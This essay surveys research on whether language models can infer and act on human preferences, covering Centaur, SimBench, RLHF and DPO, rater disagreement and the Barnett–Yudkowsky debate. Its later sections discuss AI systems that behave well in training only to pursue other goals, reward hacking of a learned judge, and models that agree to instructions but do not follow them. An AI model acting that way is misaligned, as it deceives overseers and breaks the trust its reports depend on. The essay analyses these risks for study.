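*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model that predicts what participants in psychology experiments will do. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments in plain English, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. They then compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, much as IRL researchers design a planner.

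The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. The table also converts each score back into a typical probability.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
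| Choice between three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The middle column is better evidence about general learners than Centaur's impressive lead, because the original Llama had no special training on these experiments and still came close to models that experts had built for them. When the task changed to three slot machines, which Centaur's training data did not include, Llama did much better than the psychologists' model, which did little better than guessing.

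Part of Centaur's success comes from patterns in each participant's record. A run of identical key presses, for example, makes the next one easy to guess without knowing what the key does. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the four experiments on which Centaur did best. It still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and again when they were replaced with an instruction to press J every time. When given only the list of keys the participant had pressed, it beat them on two of the four.

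The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because the record still described what participants had done, and a good predictor should be able to infer from it whether they were obeying. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it was making at least some use of the instructions.

A more serious problem appears when Centaur has no record of past choices to follow. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds that the behaviour Centaur then generates systematically diverges from human data. Binz and colleagues had reported better results on a slot-machine task, where simulated participants earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, so how closely Centaur matches people may depend on the task. The problem matters for Ruth because her employer might want to know what she would do in a new office, where Centaur would have no past purchases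 to work from.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on a different kind of prediction. Each model had to say how a group's answers would divide among the options, using questions from 20 datasets that ranged from moral dilemmas to economic games. In outline, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − error of the model's prediction / error of an even split).

Suppose 70% of Ruth's office would take fruit. An even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 58% is wrong by 12 points and scores 40, while one that predicts 95% is wrong by 25 points and scores −25. (The benchmark itself uses the average error of an even split across a whole dataset, so that evenly divided questions don't distort the result.)

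The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people largely agree but worsened them where people are divided, because it led the model to predict too much agreement. Accuracy also varied across groups and was lowest for religious and ideological ones. The participants came from more than 130 countries, but every question was in English, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models would do in the languages participants speak at home.

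Models seem better at predicting what will change people's answers than at predicting the answers themselves. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments, then compared the 476 effects it predicted with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, as high as or higher than that of human forecasters. A model could therefore be right that a poster about salt would sell more fruit but wrong about how many people buy fruit now.

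### The assumption that people are rational

One experiment in Centaur's training data offers a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so someone who maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain 3. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind. They ran the tests in 2024 and compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the choices that maximise expected value.

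They also gave the models a test of inference that Jern, Lucas and Kemp had devised for people. Someone chooses between groups of sweets, and the observer ranks 47 such choices by how strongly each suggests that the person likes one particular sweet. Taking it instead of two other sweets, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. Here are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

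| Model | Predictions and people's actual choices | Predictions and expected value | Inferences about sweets and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, so they were far less consistent than GPT-4o had predicted. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices.

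But GPT-4o's inferences about what someone likes were almost indistinguishable from people's. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people also assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models appear to have learned how people interpret one another better than how people behave. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, people departed further from the rational model, and GPT-4o correlated more closely with people (0.87) than with the best rational model (0.74).

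All five models are now old, and later studies have mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason choose more rationally than other models, and maximise expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models play participants who forecast demand for a product. In a stable market, forecasters should ignore random ups and downs, but people shifted their forecasts by 59% of the gap between actual and forecast demand. The models made the same mistake to a smaller degree. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. They found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

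These studies measure the choices a model makes for itself or while playing a participant. They don't show whether current models make the 2024 mistake when they predict other people's choices, because a model could choose rationally itself and still predict correctly that Ruth won't. The mistake seems correctable. Centaur, whose training data included the same collection of gambles, predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did. This kind of training teaches a model which gambles people take, but not whether people are wrong to take them.

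### Inferring goals from actions and requests

Models are worse at inferring what someone wants from a long series of actions than from a single simple choice. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could state the preference behind demonstrations they were shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models able to process images, correctly identified about 63% of preferences concerning particular options and 52% of those concerning whole sequences. In some scenes, no model identified the preference. The image-based models also succeeded on largely different examples in the study's two settings, which suggests that they were responding to details of the scene and had not learned a general way to infer preferences.

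*Inferring the Unspoken* attributes the shortfall partly to weak theory of mind. But a model can also answer incorrectly because it didn't notice what happened, didn't remember it or chose the wrong description.

Timing also matters, because a helper has to act before it has all the evidence. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot that helps a person without being given a list of possible goals. Small language models ranked the right goal first 56% of the time and in their top three 87% of the time. They first guessed correctly 41% of the way through the task, but they kept making wrong guesses until almost 60% of the way through and made about 13 mistakes per task.

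The same simulation included a method called GOOD, which adds explicit Bayesian reasoning about goals described in words. Its first correct guess came much earlier, after 24% of the task, but its last wrong guess came just as late and it made slightly more mistakes. This is weak evidence against the hope that adding a formal procedure to a general learner will fix its errors, although more capable models might use the procedure better.

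Requests in plain language give a model more information about what a person wants. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), models and people had to act on ambiguous instructions, such as a request for a red key when several were within reach. With a few worked examples of the reasoning in its prompt, GPT-4o chose feasible actions 24% more often than with a prompt that relied on common sense, and 9% more often than the human participants. With the common-sense prompt, it did worse than the participants. Without the examples, it and a second model often chose a possible but inefficient action, such as fetching two keys, in cases where people picked the convenient one.

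Sometimes a system has no request to follow and must decide which goals are worth pursuing. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models a task in which they set their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. The five included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, which had been trained on millions of human choices but still didn't choose human-like goals in this unfamiliar task. The study didn't ask the models to describe what people would do, so it doesn't rule out that they could.

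### Telling a mistake from a preference

If Ruth reaches for the fruit button, hits the crisps button and groans, nearly anyone can tell that she wanted fruit. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of theory-of-mind tests for language models, includes cases like this. In one task, the model reads about a failed action and must say what the person was trying to do. In another, it must judge whether the harm a person intended matches the harm that resulted. Both tasks test an ability that a preference learner needs, but Ruth's evening crisps are a different problem, because she presses the right button and gets what she was reaching for. A model could interpret failed actions well and still assume that every successful action reflects a preference.

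*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models tend to treat a choice as a sign of preference even when it is weak evidence of one. For example, someone who takes two dollars instead of one yen has shown almost nothing about whether she would prefer one dollar to one yen. The paper hypothesises that a model will nevertheless infer from the choice that people prefer dollars. It also proposes that models imitate human biases even when their training text explicitly describes the behaviour as a bias, so psychologists' reports of human error could make models more prone to the same errors.

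If this is right, it weakens one argument for the general route, the one that relies on people having already labelled many of their mistakes in writing. A model trained on sentences like "participants were wrongly influenced by an irrelevant number" may learn mainly to be influenced by irrelevant numbers. But a model could copy a mistake and still recognise it, just as many psychologists can explain anchoring and still be influenced by it when they buy something. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers would have to test how it judges other people's choices as well as how it makes its own.

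The most encouraging evidence comes from Horter and colleagues, who let a language model adjust β when it suspected a bias. They report that this improved the reward model even when the bias detection was imperfect, so a useful system may not need a complete theory of human error. But unlike their test questions, Ruth's choice of snack has no correct answer to check against. They also ask what it means to recover a person's "true" preference when it is not the one she expressed or chose.

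A direct test would use people who behave identically but want different things. For example, one person buys crisps every evening and tells a friend they are the best part of her day, while another buys them just as often and writes that she has failed again. A model should distinguish the two from these statements, and its answer should be uncertain when it is given only the purchases. Harder versions could replace the second buyer's statement with a sigh, a doctor's letter or a polite lie. Researchers could compare the model's answers with those of human judges and with what each buyer says a week later. Scored results from such tests on current models seem to be missing, which leaves the ability that matters most to the theorem with the least evidence.

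### Whether more capable models do better

If the optimistic claim is right, models will understand people better as they become more capable in general. Results from Hu and colleagues' benchmark support this. Within families of models, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Across models, scores correlated at 0.94 with those on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. We would expect such a high correlation if predicting people mostly draws on the same abilities as other tasks, though larger models also tend to have more data and better training.

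Letting a model reason for longer did not help on that benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extra reasoning and 40.8 without it. In Liu and colleagues' study, the effect of reasoning depended on the task. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people's inferences about sweets from 0.65 to 0.95. Its correlation with people's actual gambles rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, and its average squared error on the gambles increased. Careful reasoning is a good way to work out what a choice implies, but a poor way to predict what people will do when they aren't reasoning carefully themselves.

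Research on strategic games suggests that greater capability may even make models less like people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent studies in which more capable models reason towards a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and play less like people.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found no reliable benefit from model size or step-by-step reasoning in a test of shopping decisions. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard and a premium version of a product after reading a sentence that might describe the purchase as a small treat or an ordinary one. The products and prices stayed the same. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the context suggested pleasure.

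People respond to such contexts too. Sun and colleagues tested a theory that a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They could check ten of the models for these two changes by varying quality and price separately, and only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both. The models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's, but usually not for the reason the theory gives. Part of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory, since the models were compared with its predictions and not with people answering the same questions.

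Stronger models have become better at reproducing people's judgements about simple choices and at predicting how groups will answer, but the evidence on individual behaviour is mixed. For the general route, reproducing judgements may matter more than predicting behaviour, because a designer who asks what Ruth would want on reflection relies on the model to interpret her as thoughtful people would.

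### What the scores can show

Centaur's predictions are scored against what people did. Even a perfect score would only put a model in the position of Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the whole policy and still can't tell whether Ruth eats crisps because she loves them or because she gives in to temptation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, human or not, without proposing how a mind produced it. That wouldn't matter for a system meant only to predict purchases, but it is a reason not to treat prediction as evidence about what people want.

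The test with sweets compared GPT-4o's inferences with those made by other people. The correlation of 0.97 shows that GPT-4o shares most of the assumptions people use when they interpret a choice. Nobody checked the inferences against the chooser's real tastes. They may well be right for sweets, where people rarely act against their own wishes, but the same assumptions would lead to the conclusion that Ruth wants crisps in the evening.

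The problem can remain even in simulations, where the programmers know what the simulated person wants because they wrote the preferences. They also wrote the rule that turns those preferences into actions. If that rule makes the person act sensibly, a model that assumes people act sensibly will do well, but its score won't measure how well it would infer the preferences of someone who doesn't.

Human judgments are also least reliable as a standard when people disagree. In the doughnut experiment by Evans and colleagues, 54% of people thought that a frequent doughnut-buyer really preferred the vegetarian café. A benchmark that treated the majority's answer as correct would give full credit for "café" and none for "doughnuts". Scoring the whole distribution of answers, as Hu and colleagues do, would at least reward a model for predicting how divided people were.

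Measuring progress by agreement with people can also penalise correct answers. If Ruth keeps buying crisps and most judges conclude that she likes them, a model that correctly recognised the purchases as lapses would score lower.

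## Getting a capable system to act on people's preferences

Suppose Ruth's employer replaces the snack machine's old code with a general learner whose model of what she wants is as accurate as her closest colleague's. The learner can predict what she will say tomorrow about tonight's snack. It can also report what it has learned, by answering "fruit" when somebody asks what she really wants at six o'clock. Neither ability ensures that the machine will act on her preferences and give her fruit because she wants it. A salesman could understand Ruth just as well, admit that she will be sorry tomorrow, and still sell her crisps.

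### Why an accurate model is not enough

A simple planning system chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

where P is the probability of each outcome and U is a number for how strongly the system favours it. Everything the system knows about Ruth, including what she wants, goes into P. Suppose the designers have set U to profit, and the machine makes 60p on crisps and 20p on fruit. Ruth accepts fruit 90% of the time when the machine offers it, and crisps 50% of the time. Offering fruit therefore earns 18p on average and offering crisps earns 30p, so the machine offers crisps. If it then learns that she gives in 80% of the time after a long meeting, crisps earn 48p on those evenings, and it has a reason to save its brightest advertisement for them. The machine now understands Ruth better, and she is worse off.

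In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives you no reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Similarly, you can learn what other people want without wanting them to get it, as hunters and soldiers do with their targets.

Language models complicate this picture because their predictions become their behaviour. A model that has learned how considerate colleagues write will often write considerately, even though nobody specified a U for it. Byrnes thinks this explains why current models mostly seem nice. In a partly invented example, he supposes that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after practice on problems with checkable answers.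 On a logarithmic scale, learning to predict text supplies about 156 bits of the improvement, and the other two stages together supply about 8.

He expects this protection to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the system achieves it. Human feedback may not restore the protection, because a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise earns the same reward from raters as one that would continue to behave well.

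Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the machine as much as to Ruth. If the machine gives her fruit every evening, it may want her to be content or it may want to avoid being replaced, and watching it do the same for a thousand more evenings would not show which.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people more hopeful about giving AI the right goals. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His argument was about whether AI would reliably report human values, and he did not accuse them of thinking that AI would fail to understand people. A machine that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, but if it reliably reports how good each outcome is, designers could in principle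 use its answers as the function U in a planning system. Barnett says that MIRI used to treat finding such a function as a hard problem, separate from getting an AI to care about it.

Barnett's evidence includes an essay by Yudkowsky in which you wish your mother out of a burning building and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse wants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as human judgement.

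Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting values into the AI's own preferences. The story of the burning building showed how much detail those preferences would need, and instilling that much detail through a difficult and unreliable process is more dangerous than instilling a single bit. He said better predictions help only in the way that smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He conceded that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4, so its older explanations did not spell out this distinction everywhere. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had never made.

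| | What MIRI claimed, according to Barnett | What MIRI claimed, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling what people want | Not the problem | Easy for a superintelligence |
| Reporting it in a form designers can use | Hard | Not what the argument was about |
| Having it guide the AI | Hard | The main difficulty, and the complexity of values makes it worse |

MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, partly supports both accounts. It says that building an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because somebody must also build it to pursue them. It also calls writing people's intentions out in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. So Barnett seems right that MIRI expected both problems, though Yudkowsky also seems right that the AI's understanding of the goals was never the main worry. Barnett himself thinks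 this history matters far less than which arguments are good now.

One commenter restated Barnett's point as the claim that a very short program can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. Another participant objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody considers a solution. A third replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning throughout. This answers the phone comparison well, but someone still has to make the system act on the model's advice.

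A short description of the right goal may not help if wrong goals have short descriptions too. As a system's model of the world improves, pointing to anything in that model takes fewer bits. Suppose that in a weak system "what Ruth wants" takes 300 bits to specify and "whatever makes Ruth press the approval button" takes 280, and that in a stronger system they take 50 and 30. The right goal is now much easier to specify, but the difference is still 20 bits, so a simplicity prior still favours the wrong goal by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely training resembles such a prior.

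A defender of MIRI's position gave another reason to expect an AI's understanding to improve faster than its preferences. False beliefs about Ruth lead to bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind them will probably cause errors in chemistry and economics too, but wanting the wrong thing for Ruth doesn't make the AI's predictions worse. A critic replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions, and that their corrections become more detailed as training continues. That seems right for behaviour that developers see and recognise as bad. But an AI with an unrelated goal would also behave well in training if it expected good behaviour to help it achieve that goal.

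### How accurate the model must be

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as good enough. One participant agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at extracting preferences but thought the standard should rise with an AI's power. Barnett thought this fit poorly with the burning building example, since it doesn't take superhuman judgement to see what is wrong with throwing your mother out of the building. He asked whether a moral and intelligent person with godlike powers would destroy the world despite the best intentions. The participant answered "probably yes", partly because being a good neighbour does not make someone a good judge or a good general.

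Another participant, who also defended MIRI's view, thought this was beside the point. Making an AI accept correction should take much less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, which should take much less than giving it an ideal version of human values. But this participant thought that even making an AI accept correction would take a great deal of information.

How accurate a model of preferences needs to be could depend on how it is used. Suppose a function scores 1,000 possible snacks. It is right about 999 of them but gives the highest score to the last, which tastes of soap. Somebody who asks it about a snack chosen at random gets a good answer 99.9% of the time, but a machine that searches all 1,000 for the highest score picks the soapy snack every time. Barnett's standard of human-level judgement may therefore be adequate for advice, or for choosing among ordinary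 options, but not for a search that is very good at finding the function's mistakes.

### Training on comparisons, step by step

The usual way to make a language model act on people's preferences is RLHF. After people have compared many pairs of its answers, developers train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Suppose Ruth asks at six o'clock what she should have. Answer A reminds her of her resolution and suggests fruit, and answer B suggests crisps. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, it gives a probability of σ(1), or 73%, that a rater will pick A. When a rater picks A, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the remaining 27%. When a rater picks B, training moves the scores the other way in proportion to 73%, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. If 80 out of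 100 raters pick A, the scores settle when they differ by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this penalty is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / λ),

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. If the original model chose A 30% of the time and B 70%, then with λ = 1 the new one chooses A 63% of the time. With λ = 0.5 it chooses A 87% of the time. Byrnes describes this kind of training as a gentle thumb on the scale, since it mostly favours some of the model's existing habits over others. He thinks the gentleness is essential, because a system that pursues the score too hard finds strange answers that the reward model overrates, much like the salt substitute.

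The score formula is already familiar. Multiplying top and bottom by e to the power r(A) gives

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

which is noisy rationality with two options and β fixed at 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as a binary logit, one of the economists' standard models of choice. An explicit theory of how people choose has therefore returned in the middle of the general route. The language model may know a great deal about tiredness and politeness, but the reward model learns from raters as though their only mistakes were random. If raters skim the answers and tend to pick the more cheerful one, cheerfulness earns a higher score. Horter and colleagues say that the method needs people to have an underlying reward function, or at least needs this to be a reasonable modelling assumption.

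Some patterns of choice do not fit the formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If raters show each of these preferences two-thirds of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison.

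*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. It has the same problem because it uses the same formula and treats the change in each answer's probability as a measure of that answer's reward.

### Raters who want different things

A reward model's input usually includes the answers but not who compared them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from this input, such as the rater's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions. They proved that with enough evenly spread comparisons, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is how often each one wins against the alternatives.

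Suppose there are two equally large groups of raters, and every rater always picks the answer they like better. One group wants the snack machine to hold people to their resolutions, and the other hates being lectured by it. The machine could suggest fruit with a reminder, hand over the crisps, list both snacks without comment, or ask Ruth to rephrase her question.

| Answer | Value to those who want reminders | Value to those who hate them | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted score |
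|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit with a reminder | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Crisps | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| List both snacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Ask her to rephrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | −0.53 |

The reward model gives the highest score to listing both snacks, which neither group much wants, although either of the first two answers would have more than twice the average value. The list wins because everybody prefers it to being asked to rephrase, and the comparisons don't record how slight that preference is. If the developers left out the request to rephrase, the other three answers would tie. Adding raters would not help. The same problem could arise with Ruth as the only rater, if she wanted one snack at nine in the morning and the other at six at night.

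Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a similar result in real survey data. They used a survey question in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Ranking by win rate put the third option first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. Ranking by estimated average reward put "not at all likely" first. They also showed that changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the top option by win rate, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

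Developers shouldn't always aim for the option with the highest average value to users, but when they do, comparisons are not always enough to identify it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on paying for college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of value each time it mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, but four out of five raters vote against it. If the poorer students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons may not determine how options rank by average value.

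*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get. It describes the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. Its measure is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves. In the table, this ratio is 5/2. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2, so with β = 10, some population would get only about a fifth of the value possible. Nash learning, which looks for answers that no others would beat on average, matches this limit. Standard training can do exponentially worse as β grows. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that ordinary users fare this badly.

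Developers can at least look for disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to produce a range of scores for each answer, and tested them on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A model that gave each answer a score near the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

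This kind of caution suits dangerous requests better than requests for snacks. In the table, the raters disagree most about the first two answers, so a cautious reward model would favour the list of snacks even more strongly. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, sees detection as the method's main use. Developers can take a wide range of scores as a sign to look more closely at their data and perhaps to record more about the raters. They would need more than single comparisons from anonymous people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, so pairwise choices are not enough.

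### Asking in words

The employer could tell the machine to give Ruth what she will be glad of tomorrow, instead of collecting comparisons. Then nobody has to average her wishes with those of strangers or assume that her mistakes are random.

But the instruction works only if the system tends to follow instructions, and developers create much of that tendency by training it on examples and comparisons. If raters rewarded answers that sounded obedient, the system may have learned to sound that way rather than to follow instructions.

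Comparisons are useful too, because raters can recognise a good answer that nobody could have described beforehand. They can also expose a misunderstood instruction. If the system treats "glad" as "cheerful when asked", its answers will look wrong to somebody who knows Ruth, and a new comparison can correct it. The two methods seem to work best together, with developers explaining what they mean in words and then using comparisons to check whether the system follows the instructions as intended.

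Byrnes doubts that developers will still be able to specify an AI's goals in words. He expects future systems to get their goals from reinforcement learning rather than from human text, and reward functions are written in code. Such a system could understand an English instruction perfectly and still pursue whatever the code rewards. He would also object to using a trained judge of good behaviour as the reward function, because it would reward the system for avoiding getting caught as well as for avoiding bad behaviour. His argument depends on a change in how developers build AI that may not happen.

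### Evidence of the gap

Tests have found gaps between what language models say and what they do. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models were given 50 files to work through and an instruction about how to do it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions but followed it in none. Across the six models, the agreement rate was above 90%, but no model fully complied in any of the 60 sessions.

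*The Compliance Gap* argues that this is inevitable when raters see only text. The argument has some merit, because those raters can't tell a kept promise from a broken one and so reward both equally. But training can use more than text, and ten sessions per model on one task are weak evidence for a claim about all architectures and sizes.

Stating a rule more clearly doesn't necessarily help. *MetaAct* (2026) tested language model agents on tasks including simulated shopping and science experiments. On the shopping task, the violation rate was 39% with the relevant rule in the prompt and 40% without it. On the science task, it was 70% either way. When the researchers turned the rule into code that blocked forbidden actions, violations fell to 1% on the shopping task and 0% on the science task. This approach, like locking the crisps drawer after five o'clock, works well if somebody can write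 the rule. But it doesn't make the machine aim to protect Ruth's health, and it doesn't protect anything the rule leaves out.

Training can change the behaviour itself. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes, and compliance rose from 4% to 90%. Its ability to list the constraint when asked, already poor, fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. A second method, which rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients, achieved the same compliance but damaged reporting even more. The researchers think this method taught the model to suppress particular words in every context. A snack machine trained this way might stop offering crisps to everyone, not just Ruth, and be unable to say why.

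A model can therefore lack any one of the three achievements while having another. It can report a limit but ignore it, or follow a limit it cannot report. The ingredients experiment also shows why we should not judge training by compliance alone, since the model had learned what to leave out but not whom the rule was for.

Researchers have begun to look for where an agent's knowledge fails to affect its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that move through simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs partly from what the agents reported and partly from their internal activity, and used IRL to estimate how the agents valued each action. Their results suggest that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action rather than from a lack of information.

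IRL alone cannot show whether an agent that walks away from its goal is planning badly or wants something else, and the same was true of Ruth at six o'clock. But researchers can run experiments on an agent that they couldn't run on Ruth. Okcu and colleagues replaced the beginning of an agent's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, then forced the agent to choose, and its action followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the agent's internal activity while it reasoned gave them much less control.
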